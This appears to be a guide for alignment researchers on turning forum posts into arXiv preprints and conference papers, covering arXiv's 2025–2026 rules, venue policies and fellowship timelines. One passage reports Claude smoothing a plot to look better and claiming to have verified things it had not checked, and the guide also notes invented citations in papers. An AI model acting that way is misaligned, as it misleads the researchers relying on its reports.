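After submitting to a conference, authors wait for the reviews and then usually write a rebuttal, which answers the reviewers' objections. A good rebuttal may need new experiments within a week or two. If the conference rejects the paper, the authors revise it, reformat it for another venue and wait again.

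None of the alignment researchers in these discussions logged their hours on rebuttals, and the figures Vance and Muehlhauser exchanged in 2012 came from an anecdote and a hypothetical. A commenter on *Publish or perish* called machine learning conference reviewing "atrocious" but didn't say how many hours it took.

The top conferences reject most submissions. NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, or about 25%, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). If every attempt had a 25% chance, papers would need four attempts on average, and fewer than half would be accepted within two. Good papers have better odds, and authors can improve a paper between attempts, but a scholar should still plan for at least one rejection.

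Three attempts at three months each take nine months, much longer than most fellowships, but little of that is working time. Reformatting a paper twice would take about six hours at the median rate that LeBlanc and colleagues found, while one extra experiment for a reviewer could take a week. The work that review adds therefore depends mostly on what the reviewers ask for, which authors can't know when they decide to submit.

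### How much time do AI tools save?

Since 2022, AI tools have almost certainly made it faster to turn a forum post into a paper, but nobody seems to have timed the work with and without them. The available evidence covers separate parts of the work.

AI tools are very good at typesetting. *Can an AI assistant handle the tedious parts of academic writing?* (2026) describes how the biostatistician Ryan Peterson used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a manuscript from one journal's template to another's. The agent rewrote the author details, copied in the new style files and fixed three rounds of errors. Peterson suspected that one error came from tables or special characters, but the agent traced it to underscores in a bibliography entry. The post doesn't give the number of hours this took. Claude wrote nearly all of the post, which is a reason to discount its enthusiasm a little.

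*Claude Code for the Working Mathematician*, a mathematician's guide from July 2026, rates Claude above almost anyone at fixing LaTeX problems. Claude's TikZ diagrams are often perfect but sometimes fail completely, with no obvious pattern. The guide also recommends Claude for checking that a paper's notation is consistent. Claude's prose is less useful, because it tends to be wordy and to emphasise the wrong points.

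These are mostly the tasks that Manheim considered worthless, so if AI tools do them, a larger share of the work left to authors should be useful. The only estimate for changing formats comes from a company assessing its own product. *Bibby AI* (2026) estimates that the company's writing tool will save researchers about 7.6 hours a month, with the largest saving per task when they move a paper to a different venue. The estimate comes from a model based partly on interviews with new users, and nobody had yet checked it against what users did.

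The best evidence on how long drafting and literature review take comes from climate science. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) logged the time that 13 climate scientists spent on a report about the stability of a major system of Atlantic currents, using an assistant built on Google's Gemini models. The scientists produced about 8,000 words in a combined 46.5 hours. They guessed that a similar report would normally take 100 to 200 hours, which would make the work two to four times faster with the assistant.

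This comparison has no control group, and the log doesn't include any proofreading done outside the tool. Several authors also work for Google DeepMind. Even with the assistant, the scientists had plenty to do. In the final report, 58% of the sentences contained points that were missing from the AI's draft, and the scientists also removed a claim of "full scientific consensus" that the currents were weakening.

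Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, delegated much more to Claude Opus 5.5, which collected the data, ran the statistics and wrote the first draft of a paper on arXiv submissions in about 3.75 hours. Contaldi thought the same work would have taken at least a working week by hand. But the 3.75 hours cover only the work up to the first complete draft on 22 October, and the paper is dated five days later.

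Contaldi's results are indirect evidence that papers now take less work to produce. Since December 2025, submissions to arXiv outside computer science have run 17% above their previous trend. The main AI category shows no such jump, but it was already growing by 47% a year.

An earlier study, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), found that scientists who start drafting with AI post 24% to 89% more papers. If they work the same total hours, each paper takes them 19% to 47% less time. Contaldi explains that critics dispute the result because the study assumes a scientist adopted AI in the first month a detector flagged one of their abstracts, and a flag is more likely in a month when they post a lot of papers.

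Beginners may save less time with AI. In *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (2026), graduate students disagreed about whether AI had saved them time. One thought a literature review from scratch would have taken longer, while another saved no time and learned mostly from reading the original papers.

AI may speed up further experiments more than writing, since much of the work is programming. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven technical staff at METR, which evaluates AI models, completed tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster with Claude Code. The figures rely on an AI model's guesses of how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. They cover only tasks for which staff used Claude Code, presumably because they expected it to help.

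Some of the saved time goes into checking. *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes supervising Claude through an entire theoretical physics paper in two weeks, which Schwartz would have expected to take three to five months alone. The paper took 110 drafts and 50 to 60 hours of Schwartz's time. The first draft was ready after three days and looked professional, but its central formula was wrong. Claude had also smoothed a curve to make a plot look better and claimed to have verified things it hadn't checked. Converting a post is easier because the writer already knows the results and can compare the draft with them.

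New citations are riskier, since they can't be checked against the original post. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* counts at least 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, about 1% of those accepted, that cite sources that don't exist. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with such references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that invented references at SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The mathematician's guide reports that Claude invents citations much less often than it used to, but still advises against trusting it with a bibliography.

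An author can look up 40 references at five minutes each in a little over three hours. That is a small effort compared with the embarrassment of citing an invented paper or the penalties arXiv now imposes for unchecked AI text. Checking that each source supports the sentence that cites it takes longer, and an author who let AI do the literature review may have to read many of the papers for the first time.

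If the time saving the climate scientists reported applied to Rice's 89 hours, the conversion would take 21 to 41 hours, or about 5% to 10% of a ten-week fellowship. A scholar whose post already contains all the results might manage this with current tools. One who still has experiments to run, or who finds during the literature review that someone else has already published the result, should allow considerably more time.

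## Will arXiv accept a converted forum post?

arXiv has accepted many papers that began as forum posts, but it has also refused good ones without explaining why. An experimental result rewritten as a conference paper has the best chance. Surveys and opinion pieces in computer science now need peer review first, and a newcomer without an established co-author usually has to find somebody to vouch for them.

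### From account to announcement

A submission goes through six steps:

1. The author registers an account, with an institutional email address if they have one.
2. They choose a subject class, such as cs.LG for machine learning or cs.CY for computers and society.
3. If they are new to that area and don't qualify automatically, they ask an established arXiv author for an endorsement.
4. They upload the paper and grant arXiv an irrevocable licence to distribute it.
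5. A moderator passes the paper, moves it to another class, puts it on hold or declines it.
6. If the paper passes, arXiv announces it in the next daily batch, and from then on it is part of the permanent record.

An endorser vouches that the author belongs in the field. The endorser should know the author or look at the paper, but doesn't have to check that it is correct. arXiv suggests asking a supervisor or colleague first. If that doesn't work, *Math Endorsement* describes how the author can look up papers they cite, click a link on each abstract page to see which of the paper's authors can endorse, and email one of them. arXiv discourages emailing many people at once.

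Holmes, the author with 28 arXiv papers, advised against listing a paper in several subject classes, because moderators from each class then check it. Dan Hendrycks recommended cs.CY for conceptual and philosophical work. For deep learning experiments, he suggested cs.LG or the classes for vision and language, and warned against using only cs.AI, the general AI class.

arXiv prefers LaTeX source files and, according to *Submission Guidelines*, refuses a PDF made from LaTeX. It does take some other PDFs. One commenter on Brauner's post made a Word document look like a LaTeX paper, printed it to PDF and had no trouble. *Policies for Format Requirements* also asks for complete references, named authors and working links to any code. A forum post that cites everything through hyperlinks therefore needs a proper reference list, and an author who posts anonymously has to give a name.

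Moderation is usually brief. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, said in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that an established author's next paper normally passes unless something raises a concern, while new authors "get a closer look". A moderator can usually decide from the title and abstract, and may already know the authors. Moderators put a smaller share of papers on hold because the papers are in the wrong category, outside arXiv's scope, nonsensical or odd enough to need checking.

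If arXiv declines a paper, the author can appeal. arXiv sometimes requires that a journal accept the paper before it will consider the appeal, and its decision on the appeal is final.

### Neel Nanda's grokking paper

In August 2022, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum published a forum post about grokking, the sudden switch from memorising examples to applying a general rule. They had studied a small network trained on clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after a fixed maximum. They found that the network had learned to add numbers by treating them as angles and rotating around a circle.

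Brauner had suggested in the post that submitting to arXiv could be as easy as making a PDF. Nanda tried this by printing the web page to a file and uploading it. arXiv rejected the file because it didn't accept content of the type "Blog post".

Hendrycks thought the formatting was largely to blame, and reported that Thomas Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, had apparently liked the analysis itself. Brauner agreed, and thought a proper layout would probably be enough because the post already had an introduction and a list of contributions. Nanda submitted a nicely typeset LaTeX version, but arXiv refused that too, this time without giving a reason. Nanda thought this was fair, given how many submissions arXiv must receive, but gave up for the time being.

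Nobody outside arXiv knows the reason for the second refusal, but it is hard to explain by layout alone. The text may still have read like a blog post. The first refusal may also have counted against the second attempt, since arXiv now warns authors to expect closer scrutiny after it has declined their work.

The work had changed in much more than layout by the time it reached arXiv in January 2023 as "Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability". Lawrence Chan, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, had joined as authors, and they had written the paper for ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, which accepted it.

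The paper also made a broader argument, using the algorithm to define "progress measures", quantities that change gradually during training even though the network's performance on new examples jumps. It used these measures to divide training into three phases, in which the network memorises the examples, builds the general algorithm and then clears away what it memorised. It tested its account of the algorithm by removing parts of the network's computation and checking how performance changed.

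Any of these changes, including the added co-authors, could have led arXiv to accept the paper. The case is good evidence that arXiv may refuse sound machine learning research submitted as a forum post, but weaker evidence about how to fix the problem, because Nanda and the new co-authors changed so much at once.

### Other refusals and some easy acceptances

Steven Byrnes had a similar experience with *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, a book-length series of posts on how to make an AI safe if it works somewhat like a human brain. He hired someone to write scripts that turned the series into a PDF using Typst, an alternative to LaTeX. arXiv declined it without saying why. Byrnes put it on OSF instead, a free platform for sharing research, which seemed fine to him.

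Byrnes was reluctant to guess at the reason but offered three possibilities: the PDF looked out of place on arXiv; the tone was casual, with some funny pictures; and the content had little mathematics and combined disciplines in an unusual way. A moderator could also easily have taken something called an "Intro" for a textbook. arXiv accepts books if they contain new research or a current review, but *Policies for specific content types* mostly excludes textbooks.

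Another commenter on Brauner's post said that arXiv had rejected AI safety work before, took weeks to decide and was especially hard on independent researchers without a PhD. David Manheim, by contrast, had posted papers while unaffiliated, didn't remember mentioning a PhD, and had never had a paper rejected as unscientific. arXiv had even accepted the paper on dynamic safety envelopes, which Manheim now calls "poorly researched garbage". It also accepted the MTAIR report, despite its plain formatting.

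Manheim guessed that arXiv would be unlikely to flag any alignment post with more than about 25 upvotes on the Alignment Forum or 100 on LessWrong. Nanda's popular post is a counterexample. Moderators don't see forum votes, and readers upvote posts without considering whether they look like papers.

Other forum work that reached arXiv by 2022 includes Redwood Research's report on training a language model to avoid rare but serious failures, and Joe Carlsmith's report on existential risk from power-seeking AI, which was posted there more than a year after its first release. These are the cases a few people recalled in one discussion, so they don't show how often arXiv accepts such work. But arXiv refused Nanda's analysis and accepted a paper its author regrets, so a quick look at the abstract is evidently not a very accurate test of quality.

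### Does a paper need 300 hours of work behind it?

Hendrycks's rule of thumb was that a paper needed at least 300 hours of work before going on arXiv, and even that might not be enough. arXiv moderators had reminded some professors that they would probably reject work at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project, and Hendrycks thought most people's first research project wouldn't be good enough either.

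At least one accepted paper took well under 300 hours. Issa Rice's paper on highly reliable agent designs took less than 170, including the original post. The Goodhart's law paper may be another, but Manheim gave no exact figure for the post it was based on.

Moderators don't know how long a paper took, so they can't be applying the rule. Hendrycks meant it partly as etiquette, because alignment researchers who uploaded every half-formed idea would annoy the moderators and make things harder for everyone else. That concern is now more relevant than the specific number of hours, since AI tools have reduced the time behind many papers, good and bad.

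### What has changed since October 2025?

All of these experiences, except possibly Byrnes's, date from before arXiv tightened its rules in response to a flood of AI-written papers. It has made four changes that matter to forum authors.

*Attention Authors*, published on 31 October 2025, announced that arXiv's computer science section will consider a review article or position paper only after a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted it. A review article, or survey, summarises existing research, and a position paper argues for an opinion. Authors must include proof of the review, or arXiv will probably reject the paper. A workshop's lighter review may not be enough, because arXiv asks for acceptance by a journal or conference. In a press release quoted by 404 Media, arXiv reported receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies".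 It said it was enforcing an old rule. Moderators had previously made exceptions for interesting papers by researchers they knew.

On 21 January 2026, arXiv stopped accepting an institutional email address as enough to qualify a new author. People who have already posted in the same section don't need an endorsement, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Others may get one automatically if they meet both of the conditions in *Math Endorsement*:

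- They have claimed ownership of an arXiv paper that a co-author submitted.
- Their email address meets arXiv's criteria for an institutional address.

This wording applies to mathematics, but computer science authors should expect much the same test. Everyone else needs a personal endorsement. arXiv announced no further changes to its endorsement rules between July and late October 2026.

The third change came in May 2026, when Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check AI-generated text. Examples include references to papers that don't exist, a chatbot's offer to revise its summary, and a table with a note to fill in the real numbers. Authors may still use AI if they report any significant use and take responsibility for the result. The Next Web reported that a section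 chair has to confirm each ban and that authors can appeal.

Dietterich said that after the ban, arXiv would accept an author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue had accepted them. By July, Sigurðsson was describing a milder policy to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year. arXiv then requires peer review in "a number of cases", depending on the offence, and typically lifts the requirement after three peer-reviewed papers.

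arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed, so one scholar's invented reference could get a mentor suspended as well. How often this will happen is unclear. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, pointed to an estimate that thousands of manuscripts with invented references will appear on arXiv every year. Richardson doubted that arXiv's staff could judge them all and hear the appeals.

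arXiv's latest change, which took effect on 1 October 2026, limits each person to submitting two new papers per calendar month and having three active at once. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies only to the submitter, not to every author. A mentor whose four scholars all finish in the same month could submit two of their papers and leave the others to co-authors who already qualify.

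Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, says that rejected papers count towards the limit. Someone who uploaded a crude PDF and then a LaTeX version in the same month, as Nanda did, would now have no attempts left until the next month. Waiting times are also less predictable. Boboris counted almost 9,000 support tickets from September's submissions, and Dietterich told Gault (2026) that the flood of weak papers can delay good ones "for days or weeks".

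### Which kinds of post are most likely to get through?

**Experimental results** fit arXiv best, because it mainly exists for research articles. The author should use a conference template, give the methods and references in full, and keep the tone neutral. Small projects are riskier, because arXiv lists course projects, undergraduate research and "very short work" among the content it typically refuses. arXiv has also complained about thin papers and about authors who split one study into several. A researcher with three short posts on the same experiment would do better to combine them.

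**Surveys** of alignment research now need peer review before arXiv will accept them if they belong in computer science. A survey that collects and analyses new data is easier to justify as a research article. *Understanding AI alignment research*, for instance, assembled thousands of documents and counted them. A post that summarises the main research agendas and comments on each would almost certainly count as a review.

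Forecasts could be accepted or refused, depending on their content. A report like Ajeya Cotra's on when transformative AI might arrive contains a quantitative model that other researchers can examine and rerun, so its author can present it as original research. A post that gives a date and some reasons is closer to an opinion piece, which arXiv typically refuses in any subject.

Acceptance is hardest to predict for **conceptual arguments**. A moderator might see a new definition, proof or classification as research, but might see an argument that a certain training method will produce deceptive AI as a position paper. A research agenda could also be rejected because arXiv's list of unwanted content includes proposals for future research. Some papers that arXiv accepted under its earlier practice might be rejected today. Carlsmith's report argues at length for a view about AI risk, and the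 agent designs paper discusses why people work on a research programme. A moderator could reasonably ask for proof that either had been peer reviewed.

Submitting to a class outside computer science may not avoid the rule. Moderators can move a paper to the class where they think it belongs, and arXiv has told its other sections that they may adopt the rule too.

Unaffiliated researchers with conceptual work have the most difficulty because they may face two obstacles, endorsement and peer review. Unlike a professor, they have no institutional address, so they can't get automatic endorsement even after claiming a co-authored paper. They must find an endorser who works in the right area of computer science and recognises the argument as part of the field, and arXiv tells endorsers to turn down work that is entirely disconnected from current research. If they are endorsed, arXiv may still treat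 a conceptual paper as a position paper, which must first be accepted by a conference or journal. A paper with a clear experimental result avoids this requirement. For a conceptual paper, acceptance could take many months because machine learning reviewers often expect experiments.

An independent researcher complained to arXiv in January 2026 that its endorsement rule unfairly disadvantages outsiders, and proposed letting them submit provisionally, with arXiv reviewing the paper itself. According to the researcher's *Open Letter* (2026), which gives only one side of the dispute, arXiv answered that it could not make exceptions, even after the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. Ralph Wijers, who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish.

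The easiest way to meet the endorsement rule is through a co-author, because only the person who submits the paper needs to qualify. A fellowship scholar whose mentor publishes regularly can have the mentor upload the paper, then claim authorship too. The mentor should be a real co-author. Listing someone as an author without their agreement is serious misconduct, and arXiv says it generally refers such cases to the institutions involved.

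### Where else can the paper go?

If arXiv rejects a paper, its author can still get a permanent, citable copy elsewhere. The main alternatives are easier to get into, but fewer machine learning researchers browse them.

| Repository | Who can use it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| OSF | Researchers in any field | A regular audience in machine learning |
| Zenodo, run by the physics laboratory CERN | Researchers in any field | A subject check that would tell readers the work is serious |
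| PhilPapers and its archive | People writing philosophy | Readers looking for experiments or code |
| University repositories | Usually only the university's own members | Access for independent researchers, and a wide readership |

OSF and Zenodo suit almost any kind of post, including a long series like Byrnes's. Both can give a paper a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes it easier to cite. The open letter about endorsement is itself on Zenodo, which shows the appeal of an open repository, but readers can't infer much about a paper from its being there.

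The commenter who had trouble with arXiv recommended PhilPapers for its milder moderation. It suits conceptual arguments about goals, agency or ethics. Its readers may know the relevant philosophy better than a machine learning reviewer would, but they are less likely to train AI models.

University repositories can be quick. After the October 2025 change, the Stanford Digital Repository invited computer scientists to deposit their surveys and position papers and get a DOI immediately. But only Stanford authors can use it, so it doesn't help researchers without an affiliation there.

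None of these repositories fully replaces arXiv. The newsletters and recommendation tools that Brauner valued are less likely to pick up a paper on OSF. Richardson observed that in AI, a complete paper on arXiv can itself be "a status-conferring accomplishment". An upload to Zenodo probably doesn't carry the same status. Researchers with a survey or position paper can post it to one of these repositories while they wait for peer review, then resubmit to arXiv with proof of acceptance. arXiv may still decline it, since it reserves the right to reject work that a journal has already published.

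## In what order can the post and the paper appear?

Authors can publish the forum post before the paper, after it or on the same day. The main machine learning venues don't treat an unreviewed post or preprint as an earlier publication, and a workshop without proceedings leaves authors free to submit the same paper to a conference. Authors are more likely to get into trouble by linking an anonymous submission to their signed post, or by sending one paper to two archival venues at once. (An archival venue is one where acceptance counts as formal publication.)

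### What each venue allows

The table compares the ICLR 2027 author guidelines, the ICML 2026 call for papers, the NeurIPS 2026 main-track handbook and the rules of two venues without a single annual deadline. ACL Rolling Review handles reviewing for natural language processing conferences. Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) is an online journal that takes papers all year under its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*.

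| Venue and year | Does a public post or preprint count as prior publication? | Can authors promote the work during review? | Can the paper go to a workshop too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2027 | No | The anonymity rules contain no ban | Yes, if the workshop has no proceedings |
| ICML, 2026 | No | Yes, but never as an ICML submission | Yes, if the workshop has no proceedings |
| NeurIPS, 2026 | No; the template has a setting for signed preprints | Check the current handbook | Check the current handbook |
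| ACL Rolling Review, policy from 2024 | No, but authors must declare a signed preprint | Yes, at any time | Check the current call |
| TMLR, 2026 | No | Authors may post signed preprints at any time | Yes, if the workshop declares in writing that it is non-archival |

ICLR's wording suits forum authors best because it exempts papers that have appeared on "non-peer reviewed websites (like arXiv)", which plainly include LessWrong. ICLR used almost the same wording for 2026. ICML's wording may change sooner. Its organisers have released the call for 2027, and Huang, Mairal and colleagues announced changes to reviewing in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, so anyone submitting in January should read the new call.

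Natural language processing used to have much stricter rules. ACL Rolling Review's old policy barred authors from posting or advertising a non-anonymous preprint from one month before the deadline until the review ended, so anyone who also wanted to publish a forum post had to do it before that period or wait months.

### How a workshop paper becomes a conference paper

Conferences and journals refuse papers that have been published in another archival venue or are under review at one, so that reviewers don't repeat work and one result doesn't earn two publications. A non-archival workshop offers reviews and a poster session but doesn't formally publish the paper, so a conference can still accept it later. The same work can therefore go from forum post to workshop to conference, and the authors can improve it each time.

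Authors don't have to wait for one stage to finish before starting the next. ICML exempts papers that authors are presenting, or have already presented, at workshops without proceedings. ICLR's exemption mentions only past presentations, but its ban on parallel submission applies to conferences and journals, so submitting a paper to ICLR and a non-archival workshop at the same time looks safe. The workshop has to permit it too, and its call for papers should state whether it does.

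This sequence doesn't work if the workshop publishes proceedings, because that counts as the paper's one formal publication. A student who wants a line on their CV may learn this only after publishing there. Authors also can't submit to ICLR and TMLR at the same time.

TMLR is unusually strict about prior publication. It refuses expanded versions of conference papers, and any text, figures or results that the authors have reused from an archival venue. A paper can sometimes appear in TMLR first and at a conference later, since TMLR gives some accepted papers a certificate that lets their authors present at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML.

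Splitting a project into several papers can also cause trouble, because ICML treats an author's other submissions to the same conference as prior work to discourage "thinly sliced contributions". If a researcher turned three posts on one experiment into three ICML papers, each might look too small to publish alongside the other two.

### Can a forum post give the authors away?

In double-blind review, authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names, but a signed forum post can reveal who wrote the paper. A reviewer who searches for the paper's title or an unusual term from the paper may find the same graphs on LessWrong under the author's name. A reviewer who works on alignment may already have read the post.

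The venues tolerate this as long as the submission itself is anonymous. Authors have to:

- take their names out of the text, supplementary files and code. NeurIPS also asks them to leave out acknowledgements, so thanks to forum commenters must wait for the final version.
- avoid mentioning the signed version of the same work. ICLR allows a nearly identical arXiv paper "so long as you do not refer to it explicitly".
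- cite their earlier, separate work in the third person, as if somebody else had written it.
- avoid advertising the work as an ICML submission between submission and decision, if they have sent it there. The words "under review at ICML" at the top of a companion post would break this rule.

ICML doesn't count an online report as a breach of anonymity, even if it lets reviewers work out who the authors are, but it asks reviewers not to go looking. Some will still come across the post by accident. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, TMLR tells a reviewer who thinks this will affect their judgement to contact the editor in charge, who may find a replacement. ACL Rolling Review tries to give priority to reviews from people who don't know who the authors are, which gets harder the more widely the authors share their work.

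This still depends on reviewers noticing their own bias. Knowing who wrote a paper may lead a reviewer to rate it lower if the scholar is unknown, or higher if a famous mentor is named. A reviewer with the low opinion of LessWrong that Krueger described could also judge the paper more harshly because it was posted there. Authors who worry about this can post under a pseudonym, though a signed arXiv preprint will soon reveal who they are. They can also delay the post until the decision, which at ICLR means waiting nearly three months.

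### What does a weak submission cost?

Submitting an unfinished paper to see what reviewers think is riskier than it used to be. One risk at ICLR is public exposure. After the decisions, ICLR publishes every submission, including rejected ones, with its reviews and its authors' names. If authors withdraw after the deadline, ICLR names them immediately. ICLR has done this since it began reviewing in the open, but its organisers think it matters more now that AI tools can produce something that looks like a paper. In its call for papers, ICLR warns first-time authors to keep working if they aren't completely certain that everything is correct.

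When ICLR makes a rejected paper public, an author who has already posted the work under their own name loses less privacy than other authors do. But the rejection and the reviewers' reasons for it also become public, and later reviewers or employers can find them. ICLR treats a rejected paper as non-archival, so its authors can submit it elsewhere, even unchanged. ICML lets authors decide whether to publish a rejected submission and its reviews.

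ICLR's newer restriction applies to teams in which no author has had a paper accepted at a major venue. For 2027, a person can be on only one submission from such a team. In 2026, about 20% of submissions had no author among the reviewers, and ICLR rejected a quarter of those without full review. The acceptance rate for the other three quarters was about half that for papers with an author on the programme committee. A fellowship scholar whose mentor has published at a major venue avoids the limit if the mentor is a real co-author, but somebody on the team must then review at least three papers.

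TMLR rations submissions instead. Each author starts the year with a budget of 2, and every paper they submit uses some of it. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, proposed the formula for the cost to each author of a paper with *a* authors:

cost = 1 / (1 + 1/2^*p* + 1/3^*p* + … + 1/*a*^*p*)

TMLR allows nine papers a year to someone whose papers all have nine authors, which makes *p* about 0.54. A solo paper counts as 1 toward an author's yearly limit, a two-author paper counts as 0.59 for each author, and a four-author paper counts as 0.37 for each. An author can therefore have two solo papers a year, three with one co-author, or five with three co-authors.

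A simpler rule would divide each paper equally among its authors when counting their submissions, but Shah points out that people could then submit many more papers by adding names. The strictest version of Shah's formula, with *p* = 1, removes that advantage for lead authors. TMLR's more generous version doesn't remove it entirely. Under the model of shared credit that Shah uses, a lead author who added names to bring every paper to nine authors could collect about 3.2 papers' worth of credit a year instead of 2. TMLR's authorship rules forbid this, since everyone listed must have made a substantial intellectual contribution.

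Even a submission that TMLR rejects without review counts against its authors' annual budget, so a scholar working alone who submits a hastily converted post could lose half the year's budget within days. A mentor on five four-author papers can't join a sixth that year, though TMLR doubles the budget for its reviewers and editors. Papers that TMLR rejects after review stay public, but their authors can remain anonymous.

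### Should the post or the paper come first?

Posting first may bring feedback while the authors can still use it, though they can't count on getting comments. A commenter may suggest a missing baseline or point to earlier work before anyone has spent 89 hours converting the post into a paper. After the conference deadline, the authors can make changes only if the venue allows revisions, and ICLR's reviewers can ignore changes that depart too far from the original. An early post also gives readers a chance to find mistakes before the paper goes on arXiv, where the first version is permanent.

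A post also establishes a public date sooner. arXiv's date is stronger evidence, but if the preprint follows within a few weeks, the difference rarely matters.

The risk of being overtaken is harder to judge because it exists in either order. An early post could let a faster writer take the credit, as Kokotajlo warned. Authors who wait for the paper may see somebody else announce the same result first.

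Conference rules give both groups some protection. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, authors needn't discuss other people's work that became public less than two months before the paper deadline, and reviewers should treat it as independent. If ICML keeps this rule for 2027, a rival preprint from December won't count against a paper submitted on 22 January, but one from October will. The rule covers any work "made public", so a forum post from October should count too. Reviewers can only consider the post if they know about it, though, and Google Scholar may not list it.

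For a finished result, it is usually better to post first and put the preprint on arXiv within a few weeks. The authors get comments early, and rivals have little time to write up the idea before the preprint appears. Publishing the paper first makes more sense if the post would only summarise it, or if the authors doubt the result and want to check it properly before anyone sees it.

### A timeline with real deadlines

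Suppose a fellowship scholar finishes an experiment on 3 August 2026 and wants to use every stage. The workshop dates come from NeurIPS, and the later dates come from ICLR and ICML.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 August 2026 | The result is ready, and all authors open accounts on OpenReview, the site that handles submissions |
| 10 August | Forum post |
| 26 August | Preprint on arXiv |
| 29 August | Suggested submission date for NeurIPS workshops |
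| 18 September | ICLR abstract deadline |
| 25 September | ICLR paper deadline |
| 5–18 November | ICLR releases reviews, and authors reply and revise |
| 11–13 December | NeurIPS workshops |
| 16 December | ICLR decisions |
| 14 January 2027 | ICML abstract deadline, if ICLR rejects the paper |
| 22 January | ICML paper deadline |
| 3 May | ICML decisions |

The scholar sets up the accounts first because OpenReview can take two weeks to approve someone who has no institutional email address. There are 19 days between the post and the workshop date. Working 40 hours a week, the scholar would finish the conversion on 25 August if it took Rice's 89 hours. If it took 150 hours, they would finish in early September, too late for that workshop date but three weeks before the ICLR paper deadline. They might still be able to write a shorter workshop paper in time, and individual workshops can set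 later deadlines.

The post is public for 46 days before the ICLR paper is due. A commenter who contributes enough to become a co-author has to join by 18 September, because ICLR doesn't allow new authors after the abstract deadline.

The scholar presents the workshop poster under their own name while ICLR is still deciding. Suggestions from people at the poster come too late for the ICLR revision, which closes on 18 November, but early enough to use in the ICML submission. If ICLR rejects the paper, the authors have 37 days, including the holidays, to revise it for ICML. If ICML also rejects it, that decision would come almost nine months after the forum post.

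TMLR could be quicker, since it aims to decide about nine weeks after submission, though it doesn't guarantee this. If the scholar sent the paper there on 26 August instead of to ICLR, a decision might come around 28 October, seven weeks before ICLR's. If ICLR rejected the paper, the scholar could submit it to TMLR on 4 January and might have a decision by about 8 March. TMLR also considers surveys, so an author could try there first if arXiv won't take a survey without peer review, although papers over 12 pages take longer to review.

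## Why do fellowship scholars so often do both?

Most fellowship scholars who publish both a post and a paper do so because of how fellowships divide their time. Ten to twelve weeks is usually enough to write a forum post but not a paper, and many scholars then get several more funded months in which they can write the paper. MATS roughly follows this schedule, whereas LASR Labs in London expects a paper within three months.

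### What MATS asks its scholars to produce

MATS doesn't require a post or a paper. For the cohort starting on 19 January 2027, it asks for 40 hours a week over 12 weeks and lists two traditional deliverables, a research plan halfway through and a presentation at a closing symposium. In an earlier version of its guidance, MATS told applicants that their project "may result in a paper submission or blog post". All 87 scholars in the winter 2026 cohort contributed to a poster session on 28 March, according to MATS (2026).

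A scholar with a poster already has a question, a method and some graphs, so a forum post is the easiest thing to publish next. A paper is much harder at that stage. MATS found that almost all the scholars who stayed on after the winter 2023–24 programme wanted to continue their research, because ten weeks had given them momentum but left them "far from having strong results for publication".

Choosing a question can use up much of the programme. A scholar from the winter 2026 cohort wrote that their team spent about five of its twelve weeks exploring ideas and running small tests, though most teams seemed to take two weeks at most. The same scholar thought that most people worked ten to twelve hours a day on weekdays. That would total 600 to 720 hours without weekends, compared with the official 480. Even at this pace, a 150-hour conversion like Rice and Manheim's would take at least a fifth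 of those hours.

The paper usually has to wait for the extension, which typically starts about two weeks after the main programme. The extension lasted four months in 2024 and now lasts six to twelve. At 40 hours a week, six months is about 1,040 hours, so a 150-hour conversion would take 14% of that time. In January 2026, MATS reported that about 75% of scholars continued into the extension, which accounted for roughly 60% of the time scholars spent at MATS. According to more recent guidance, about 80% of applicants to the extension are accepted.

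Scholars don't need a publication to get into the extension. MATS decides from the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan and poster. So scholars have little reason to rush out a paper during the main programme, but good reason to do work their mentor wants to see continued. On MATS's *Summer 2026* page, one group of mentors tells applicants that scholars frequently get funding and mentorship to finish their project afterwards, "usually leading to a (co-)first author paper".

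Scholars who work on policy have less reason to publish twice. MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that the policy and strategy track focuses less on arXiv publications. Its scholars do more modelling and turn technical research into something policymakers can act on.

### How conference deadlines set the calendar

MATS began running three cohorts a year with its autumn 2026 programme, as it had announced that spring. The latest three cohorts each finish about four to seven weeks before a major conference deadline.

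| MATS cohort | Main programme ends | Next major deadline | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | August 2026 | ICLR, 25 September 2026 | About a month |
| Autumn 2026 | 4 December 2026 | ICML, 22 January 2027 | Seven weeks |
| Winter 2027 | 10 April 2027 | NeurIPS, around 22 May if it keeps its 2024 date | Six weeks |

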